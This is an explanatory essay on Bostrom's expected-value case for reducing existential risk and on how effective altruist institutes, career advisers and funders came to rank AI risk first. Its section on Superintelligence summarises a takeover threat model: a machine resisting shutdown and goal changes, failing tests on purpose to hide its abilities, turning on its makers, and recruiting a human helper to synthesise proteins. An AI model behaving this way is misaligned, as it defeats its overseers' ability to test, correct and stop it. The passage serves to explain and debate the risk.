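# Bostrom's expected-value case for reducing existential risk and its part in making AI risk a priority

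## What Bostrom argued in 2013, and what the argument leaves open about AI

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and directed it until it closed in 2024. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, he argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, does more expected good than almost anything else an altruist could do. The argument was well received in effective altruism, a movement, named around 2012, that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Over the next decade, effective altruists, their career advisers and their largest funder came to treat artificial intelligence as the leading existential risk. Bostrom's argument is about existential risk in general,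 and how much of that change it explains depends partly on what it can establish.

Much of the 2013 argument was already a decade old. Bostrom had defined existential risk, and stated the rule of action that follows from it, in *Existential Risks* (2002). A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he argued that until humanity settles space, energy that could support enormous numbers of lives goes unused. He concluded that safety still matters far more than speed. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses one percent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk, and no delay that anyone now has to decide about is nearly that long. So a utilitarian who counts all lives equally should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", a line that MacAskill and Assadi (2026) quote in *Beyond Existential Risk*.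 Writers have since extended the phrase "astronomical waste" to cover the loss from extinction itself, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*.

### The arithmetic

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently destroy most of its potential. Humanity could also lose that potential by stagnating permanently, or by developing advanced technology and putting it to dismal use. One of his examples of dismal use is a rich civilisation of machines that have replaced people and feel nothing.

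Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives. To apply this to the whole future, Bostrom assumes, as a simplification, that lives usually have significant positive value and that their values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever it occurs, even if the person does not exist yet and may never exist.

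For his most cautious figure Bostrom keeps humanity on Earth, with a billion people alive at any time for the billion years in which the planet stays habitable. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some action lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

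The action is worth a hundred million lives in expectation or, in Bostrom's phrasing, a hundred times the value of a million lives. Nearly all of that value comes from people who do not exist yet. If only the seven billion or so people alive in 2013 counted, the same cut in risk would be worth about 70 lives.

Bostrom then considers a future in which humanity spreads beyond Earth. If future minds run mostly on computers, he estimates room for at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and supposes that risk falls by just one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives. The journal text gives it as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. This error understates his case by a factor of ten billion, so it doesn't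 weaken the argument. That such a large error makes no difference gives some idea of how much the size of the future outweighs every other quantity in the calculation.

Bostrom writes that one might therefore argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good provided with certainty, such as saving a billion lives.

### Maxipok and its limits

Bostrom derives from this arithmetic a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Existential risk can't be reduced to zero, so the worst case is always catastrophe, and a follower of maximin should just enjoy the time left.

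Bostrom hedges the rule. It applies to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, it is at best a "prima facie suggestion", and there are other moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. He also looks beyond utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams thought that people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which an existential catastrophe would end or cripple. But the factor of 10¹⁶ comes from counting future lives, and it does not apply to a duty of loyalty. Bostrom accepts that the priority of existential risk may vary substantially from one moral theory to another.

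Another limit is that, as Bostrom has written, the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they do, and give a counterexample to maxipok. In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian streak would make the future 5 percent worse. The expected value of the future is 99 percent of its full value without the government and 95 percent with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, because the rule takes into account only whether catastrophe happens. MacAskill and Assadi also name the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a moment when values and institutions might become fixed for good, so a person could work on AI for that reason and hardly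 think about extinction.

### From existential risk to AI

Let V be the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, and suppose that a project lowers the total probability of catastrophe by Δ. The project is worth V × Δ. Bostrom's large numbers are all estimates of V. But V is roughly the same whether the project averts an asteroid, a pandemic or a hostile AI, so it cancels out when comparing projects. The comparison therefore depends on Δ, which is determined by how likely each catastrophe is and how much difference extra work would make.

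As an invented example, suppose that asteroids pose a risk of one in a thousand and that a telescope programme would remove a tenth of it, so Δ is 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that AI poses a risk of one in ten and that a research programme of equal cost would remove one ten-thousandth of it, so Δ is 10⁻⁵. The asteroid programme is then ten times better, although the AI risk is a hundred times larger. If the AI programme could remove a hundredth of its risk, it would be ten times better than the asteroid programme. With V at 10¹⁶ lives, all of these projects have enormous expected value, and the argument does not help in choosing between them.

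In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that the seriousness of a risk depends partly on how probable it is and how far people can change that probability. He also ranked ways humanity could go extinct by his own rough sense of their likelihood, mainly to give others something to discuss. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Engineered pathogens were fifth, and asteroids and comets were tenth.

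Bostrom even thought it desirable to get superintelligence early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with the other risks, above all nanotechnology. This advice appears a few pages from the first statement of maxipok. The same principle, combined with different beliefs about technology, later accompanied calls to slow AI down.

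By 2013 Bostrom was giving machine intelligence more prominence than before, though he did not explicitly rank the risks. He warns that new funding for the field might go to minor risks that established disciplines find easy to study, instead of to far more important areas. He lists machine superintelligence first among those areas, followed by advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, risks related to the simulation hypothesis, and synthetic biology. He reports that people who have examined the question typically guess that total existential risk this century is 10 to 20 percent, but he gives no separate probability for any item on the list. Nor does he estimate what a year's work on AI would achieve. He suggests that perhaps the most cost-effective step for donors is to fund analysis of a wide range of existential risks and of ways to reduce them.

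A reader who accepted all of the 2013 paper would have had good reason to fund a research institute on existential risk, and some encouragement to include AI in its programme. To rank AI as the top priority, the reader would have needed other sources for the probabilities and the prospects for useful work.

### Tiny probabilities

Many people take it as a sign that something has gone wrong when a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk outweighs a billion certain lives. They object that expected value lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs override everything else. The extreme case is called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with a huge number of happy years. He is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a number big enough to make handing over the wallet a good bet.

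Bostrom published a paper on this puzzle, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2009. In note 10 of the 2013 article, he grants that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues for the kind of ethics he is using, but he does not pursue them.

It is hard to say what should replace expected value in such cases. In one example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life and is offered a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of collecting them by 0.999, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of collecting anything is about two in 10²², and the person has in effect traded a certain year of life for nothing. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that every theory has at least one of three troubling features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing,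 however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must give up transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second option also beats anything the second one beats.

This helps Bostrom somewhat, because his critics also have an unattractive view to defend. In the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel refuses to choose between the two views. He argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. A more technical reply is to cap value, so that beyond some point a better future adds almost nothing. This defeats the mugger's argument, but it also shrinks V, which weakens the case for treating existential risk as overwhelmingly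 important.

How much the Pascal's mugging objection matters for AI depends on which probability is tiny. A 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe this century is not tiny, and Toby Ord later put the risk from AI alone at one in ten. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. But the difference a single donor or researcher makes to that risk may be tiny. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, rejected arguments that rely on such tiny probabilities. People who think a serious collective effort could change AI risk by whole percentage points don't need those arguments.

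A well-meant project might also raise existential risk instead of lowering it. An effect of 10⁻⁸ is too small to measure, so nobody can rule out an increase of that size, which by the same multiplication would mean a loss of a hundred million lives. Bostrom himself warns that clumsy precautions could easily cause a net increase in risk. His own 2002 advice on superintelligence is a fair example of how that could happen.

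### If the future stays dangerous

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts both Bostrom's ethics and his use of expected value, and disputes the size of V. In *High risk, low reward* (2023) he begins with a deliberately simple model. Each century of human existence has the same value v, and in each century humanity faces the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

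v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk r is 20 percent per century, in line with the gloomier estimates for this century, the expected value of the whole future is 4v. That is the value of four centuries, compared with ten million centuries in Bostrom's cautious scenario.

Suppose someone removes this century's risk entirely and leaves later risk unchanged. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, worth v, and afterwards faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total rises from 4v to 5v, a gain of one century's value. Halving this century's risk instead, from 20 to 10 percent, gives 0.9 × 5v = 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times v, whatever r is. When r is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

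Bostrom's own cautious numbers give a much smaller benefit in this model. A century with a billion people on Earth contains 10⁹ lives, so v is 10⁹. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ adds 10⁻⁸ × 5v, which is 50 lives, compared with the hundred million Bostrom calculated.

The two answers differ because Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ has to be a cut in the risk over the entire billion years, as Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries at a constant level of risk, the risk must be below about two in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million; the equation gives about 1.8). That is around a hundred thousand times lower than 20 percent, and the risk would have to stay that low for the whole billion years.

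Thorstad also shows that the value of reducing one risk depends on all the others. In an earlier cost-effectiveness model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, under one of the model's three estimates of biological risk. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, far above his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health work. With a total risk of 1 percent, the cost hardly changes. People who survive a pandemic could still die in another catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI will stay very dangerous for many centuries should value biosecurity less.

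Existential risk is still important on the cautious figures. A project that cut this century's risk by a hundredth of its level would be worth ten million lives. But a project that cut it by a trillionth would be worth a thousandth of one life, and anti-poverty work would do far more good.

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion can answer that risk need not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", in which it has the means to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control them, and it will be safe if it gets through. Thorstad works out this case too. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its level when risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and then falls.

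| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

In the simple model, the same effort is worth 0.1v. The very large values appear only when the danger passes quickly and the world is very safe afterward.

Bostrom gives some grounds for expecting this in his discussion of "subsequent ruination", his name for a catastrophe that strikes after humanity has reached technological maturity in good order. He thinks its probability may be extremely low. Self-sustaining space colonies would keep a disaster on one planet from ending humanity, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a mature civilisation would have superintelligent advice on what to avoid. Thorstad is not convinced. He accepts that settling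 Mars protects against asteroids, but finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take over the Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Greater political unity would give only limited help, because the largest countries already hold over 15 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have at most several times as much reason as they do to care about human survival.

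In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that a superintelligent AI, or a single authority that controlled one, might manage all the remaining risks and so end the dangerous period. He considers the question too large for one paper. If either could do this, the dangerous period could be short, and any work that helps us survive it would be very valuable, including asteroid defence and biosecurity. Work on AI would have an advantage over these only if it also made this outcome more likely, or if AI were the most likely thing to kill everyone before then.

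## How three books connected the argument to AI

The 2013 article left open how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and how much the risk could be reduced by further work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that AI is dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the giving-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI and compared it with other risks. William MacAskill, Ord's co-founder, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AI could matter enormously to later generations even if humanity survives. All three authors think the future could be immensely valuable, but their claims about AI depend on that belief to very different degrees.

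### Why a highly capable machine might be dangerous

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than any human's at nearly every kind of thinking. He first argues that if AI climbs from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, the first project to get there will probably have a lead no rival can close. To show how software could act on the physical world, he borrows a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The machine works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that come back by courier. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery, which builds better machinery. Bostrom puts little weight on the details, but he concludes that one human helper would probably be enough.

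Bostrom then argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine might have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal. That goal is far easier to program than human welfare, so builders who make no special effort may well end up with a machine that has a similar goal.

Even a goal as harmless-sounding as calculating pi could lead a machine to kill people, because some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The machine will calculate more digits if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it acquires more computers and energy. People might try to switch it off, and their bodies and surroundings contain materials it could use, so it would have reason to get rid of them. Or it might ignore them,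 and they would die when its solar panels and factories covered the Earth.

The same reasoning explains why engineers might find a fault hard to correct. Suppose they test the machine in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves well. A friendly machine will pass, but so will an unfriendly one that is clever enough to see what the test is for. The unfriendly machine may also fail difficult tests on purpose, to hide how capable it has become. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn. This can also happen without any earlier deceit. A machine built to make its sponsor happy gives good advice and earns money until it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Up to that point, every gain in ability has also improved its behaviour, so the engineers have grown more confident. If the machine is by then too powerful to stop, they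 can't correct the fault.

Bostrom claims only that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome", and he grants that the reasoning has loose ends. He warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, and he calls it "somewhat likely" that machines will surpass human intelligence this century. He cites surveys for the odds of disaster. The 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI gave a mean chance of 7.6 percent that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run. The mean across all the groups surveyed was 17.2 percent.

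Little of this came from the expected-value argument. In his endnotes, Bostrom traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about giving a purpose to a machine that people could not interrupt, and to I. J. Good, who in 1970 called for an association to deal with the dangers.

### Where the size of the future comes in

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, supports the book's conclusion with the machine's power, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. None of these is a claim about the value of future lives, so someone who cares only about people alive today could accept them all.

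The astronomical numbers appear in a box, in a chapter on what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars. If a tenth of those stars had a habitable planet, and each planet held a billion people for a billion years, there could be around 10³⁵ human lives. Computers powered by the stars could simulate far more. He estimates that they could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations in total, enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated lives of a hundred years at about 10²⁷ operations each. That is a million times the 10⁵² lives he used in 2013, but neither figure helps to rank AI against other causes.

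Bostrom also uses the vastness of space to argue that rival AI projects should cooperate. The observable universe contains more than one galaxy for every person alive, and most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Rivals therefore have selfish reasons to agree to share. A utilitarian who values each galaxy equally would be indifferent between the certain galaxy and the gamble.

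Future generations matter most to Bostrom's argument in the chapter on strategy, where he distinguishes two views. A *person-affecting* view counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide, while an *impersonal* view counts everyone equally, including people whose existence depends on the decision. On the impersonal view, he favours taking more time to develop superintelligence, because the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes in any one decade is low, while ten more years of research might make superintelligence much safer. This qualifies his 2002 advice to get superintelligence early. He still wants it to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he now thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably undesirable.

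On the person-affecting view, people now alive have reason to hurry, because almost all of them will be dead within a century anyway and a superintelligence that went well might save them. Both views are consistent with AI being dangerous, but they lead to different advice, and Bostrom's advice to go slowly depends heavily on counting future generations. When he ends the book by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", he adds that this holds at least from an impersonal and secular perspective.

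He also argues that people should work on problems that need to be solved before superintelligence arrives and on which extra effort readily makes a difference. He thinks world peace doesn't meet the second criterion, because so many people already work on it and the obstacles are so large. He judges that strategic analysis and building a community of donors and researchers meet both. He gives no figure for how much either would lower the risk.

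### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord takes his definitions of existential risk and existential catastrophe from Bostrom and adds the comparison of risks that Bostrom's 2013 paper lacked. These are his best guesses of the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
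| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Natural risks are the easiest to estimate because they have a long record. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, so the risk from nature in any one century is probably around one in 10,000.

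AI has no such record. Ord started from what he took to be the general view of experts, an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century. His final figure of one in ten then implies about a one-in-five chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. The one-in-five estimate is a judgement based on reasoning much like Bostrom's and on the fact that nobody yet knew how to make such systems share human values.

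On these figures, AI accounts for more than half of all existential risk this century and is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, which Bostrom had ranked above it in 2002. Ord says the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. An error within that margin could easily put engineered pandemics above AI, since the two estimates differ by a factor of three, but it would not raise nuclear war to the level of AI. The total also assumes that people respond to the dangers. Ord thinks it would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

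Besides probability, Ord weighs how neglected and how tractable each risk is. Other things being equal, he would prioritize risks that are near, would strike suddenly, and would come without smaller disasters as a warning.

Ord also offers arguments for readers who reject Bostrom's arithmetic. An existential catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. It would also fail earlier generations, who handed on projects they expected others to continue. A civilisation that risks its own survival lacks prudence and patience, as a reckless person does. And if there is no other intelligent life, the universe would lose the only beings able to understand it. These are good reasons to take a one-in-ten risk seriously, but, like the duty of loyalty that Bostrom took from Adams, they don't grow stronger in proportion to the number of future lives.

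In February 2024 Ord reviewed the estimates at an effective altruism conference. He said in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, and he saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. None of the rounded figures had changed much.

Ord's remarks on AI show how closely the book had followed *Superintelligence*. He said he had focused on the "classical threat scenario" of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which concerns agents, or systems that act in pursuit of a goal. When he wrote the book, the leading work towards general AI was on game-playing agents. Language models had since taken their place. They are not inherently agents, so the scenario no longer applied directly, though Ord expected people to build agents out of them. They had also been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, which gave them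 plenty of information about human values, and the difficulty now was getting the models to act on those values. He also suggested that they might level off near human ability, a guess that later models have proved wrong. But he feared that the race between Microsoft and Google would push laboratories into riskier releases. He was encouraged by how quickly governments had begun to treat AI as an existential risk.

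### Values that last

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill judges a long-term change by how much better or worse it makes the world, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway. Extinction scores highly, and so does what he calls value lock-in, when one set of values becomes fixed for an extremely long time. In the past even the strictest regimes changed, because rulers died and their successors wanted other things. An AI does not have to age, and it can make exact copies of itself. The goals of the first very powerful systems, or of the people who control them, might therefore last as long as civilisation does. Even an AI that perfectly obeyed a dictator could cause value lock-in.

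For the same reason, MacAskill separates an AI takeover from other extinction risks. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no civilisation, but after a takeover the machines might carry on one of their own, and what matters would be how good it was. His chapter on extinction is mostly about engineered pandemics and war between great powers. He reports that experts he knows typically put the chance of an extinction-level engineered pandemic this century at about 1 percent, compared with Ord's 3 percent.

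AI is one of MacAskill's main concerns, largely because of what might become permanent, but he does not rank risks on a single scale with AI first, as Ord does. The two differ partly in what they count. Existential risk, as Bostrom defines it, includes more than extinction, so Ord's one in ten already covers some futures in which people survive under the rule of machines. MacAskill also counts smaller permanent losses, which fall outside that definition.

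He goes further in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays that separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10 percent of its potential value, the expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. The numbers are illustrative, and it is much harder to know how to improve the distant future than how to prevent a pandemic. His 2026 paper with Assadi uses the same idea to argue against maxipok.

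### If only people now alive count

Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which leaves future generations out altogether. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching at once then gives a longer expected life than never launching if

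(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

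Whether it is better to delay launching AI can depend on whose interests count. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. Someone with a one-in-40 chance of dying each year has about a 78 percent chance of surviving the wait, and so about a 70 percent chance of reaching the good outcome. Launching at once gives that person an 80 percent chance. For future generations, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 percent to 90 percent, less a little for other catastrophes during the delay. The huge value of the future is therefore a strong reason to wait.

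In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one. Bostrom had already written in 2014 that this stance favours speed, so the paper's result is not a change of mind.

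### Three phases of the field

The changes of emphasis between these books fit a wider history described by Beard and Torres (2024) in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. They divide the study of existential risk up to 2020 into three phases and place themselves in the last. The first phase formed around Bostrom's 2002 paper and combined utilitarianism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. One of that paper's categories of existential disaster, the "crunch", covers futures in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman.

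Effective altruists shaped the second phase, in which longtermism replaced a commitment to transhumanism. They also brought their tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to Beard and Torres, these tests led many longtermists to choose AI safety because extra work there seemed likely to achieve more than work on nuclear weapons or climate change, even if they did not think AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

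In the third phase, researchers from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science joined. They ask how weaknesses in societies turn shocks into catastrophes, and they do not share an ethical theory.

Beard and Torres object that the earlier phases depended on moral views that few people hold. They write that effective altruists tend to repeat Bostrom's calculation uncritically, when a reader could just as well take its conclusion as proof that something is wrong with longtermism. They also think the field has concentrated on dramatic technological disasters and neglected slow ones such as soil erosion and the loss of species. They attribute this partly to the field's members, who are mostly white and male and work at a few wealthy universities. They also suspect that some critics have kept quiet for fear of diverting money from the field.

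A defender can reply that the case for worrying about AI does not need utilitarianism. Ord gives several other grounds, and Beard and Torres accept that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the subject absurd, but a weaker one to someone who asks why AI should come before poverty or climate change, because most other theories give extinction less weight than utilitarianism does.

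Beard and Torres also ask why, if doom is the default outcome, humanity could not simply stop. They accuse Bostrom of assuming that dangerous technologies are inevitable. This is partly unfair, since he claims in *Superintelligence* that people will develop every important technology *if* research continues, and he argues at length that they can influence the order and timing. But he calls the chance that everyone will hold back "almost negligible". Ord is now more hopeful. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let people see the danger in systems they already have.

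### What the books cannot show

Ideas are easy to trace from one of these authors to the next, partly because they knew each other. In the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Ord, MacAskill and Yudkowsky, along with the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. When *The Precipice* came out, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Ord as one of its own advisers in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. People in such a small circle could have persuaded each other in conversation years before anything appeared in print. The books show which arguments were available and who had adopted them, but not why anyone gave money or changed careers. A donor might have quoted the 10⁵⁸ lives while acting mainly out of fear for their own children, or have given to AI safety after watching a program win at Go.

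## The reasons that research institutes, career advisers and funders gave

Several of the organisations that came to prioritise AI risk published their reasons, some at the time and some years later. The Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy left the fullest records. People in all three had known Bostrom's argument, or the worry about AI, for years before their organisations made AI a leading priority, so what changed in those years helps show what persuaded them.

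### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology writer who thought this century would decide whether humanity thrived or failed. Its first funding was for three years. On its original website, the institute promised to study how new technology might change human beings and their condition. Anders Sandberg, a former researcher there, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

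The European Union paid for the institute's first large project, a study of the ethics of enhancing human abilities. The institute then had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work for the income. In 2008 the institute also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several topics.

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI. Participants received an early draft of the book, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. The institute then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

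"Astronomical Waste" came out in 2003, two years before the institute opened, so Bostrom's argument cannot by itself explain a turn to AI around 2010. Sandberg says that the risks from superintelligence turned out to be a much deeper subject than Bostrom had expected, and that human enhancement had come to look less important. Money may have helped too, because in 2011 Martin's school agreed to fund a new programme on the effects of future technology.

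Ord, one of the institute's researchers, helped to start effective altruism. His colleague Nick Beckstead moved to Open Philanthropy, where he led its grants for building the effective altruism community. Dewey, also from the institute, later worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, which eventually became the institute's largest funder. Effective altruism also influenced the institute, whose stated mission by 2016 was to pursue questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to progress. These criteria are very close to the effective altruists' three tests.

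### 80,000 Hours

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its career guide, 80,000 Hours describes how its priorities changed. In 2009 its founders were struck by Ord's figures showing that some health treatments in poor countries did vastly more good per dollar than others. They then looked for bigger and more neglected problems, and considered factory farming. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute introduced them to the argument about future generations.

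The guide's version of that argument uses much smaller numbers than Bostrom's. With one generation per century for 100 million years, there would be a million future generations. The guide also compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1 percent worse if only the present counts, but far worse if the future counts too, because civilisation can't recover from it.

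This reasoning led 80,000 Hours to focus on existential risk in general. To choose among the risks, it asked which were largest and most neglected. It judged that climate change was unlikely to end civilisation and that engineered pandemics were potentially more destructive, although climate change received over ten times as much investment. In 2016 it wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes, and it has ranked AI first since then.

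In an earlier profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin wrote that he and his colleagues first came across these ideas in 2009 and were sceptical, then grew more concerned the more they read. They were learning the figures on global health that same year. The founders may therefore not have come to believe these reasons in the order the guide presents them, from poverty to AI.

80,000 Hours also scored problems numerically for scale, neglectedness and solvability. Sandberg plotted the scores in three dimensions in a post on his blog, *Best problems to work on*, and used colour to show their sum. The scores are logarithmic, so adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Bostrom's argument affects only the score for scale, and raises it for every existential risk.

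In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* announced 80,000 Hours' longest problem profile so far, on existential risk from AI. The later article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives scale, urgency and neglected opportunities as the reasons for putting AI first.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it thought possible by 2030. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, it called this "a significant bet" and acknowledged that AI might plateau or prove less risky than it believed. It also ranked highly the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power. Its focus had changed since 2016 because AI had advanced and it thought the critical period might be only a few years away, not because the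 future had become more valuable.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders' judgement great weight, so Karnofsky's opinions had unusual influence over where its money went. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from being sceptical of work on AI risk to advocating it, and that this change was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take it on.

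He told the story at length in a companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he met Carl Shulman, Michael Vassar and others who later became part of effective altruism. They pointed him to "Astronomical Waste" and told him that AI was an especially important existential risk. He was interested but unconvinced. The essay drew a sweeping conclusion in about five pages, and when he tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found them crazy but hard to refute. He did not know whether anything was realistically likely to wipe out humanity, or whether governments were already dealing with it. AI was the only neglected threat that anyone suggested to him as a strong candidate, and he thought the case for it was weak.

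He was troubled most that hardly any AI experts endorsed it. He assumed that they had good objections but had not bothered to state them. His best guess at their objection was that advanced AI would be a "tool", which gives people information, rather than an "agent", which acts on its own.

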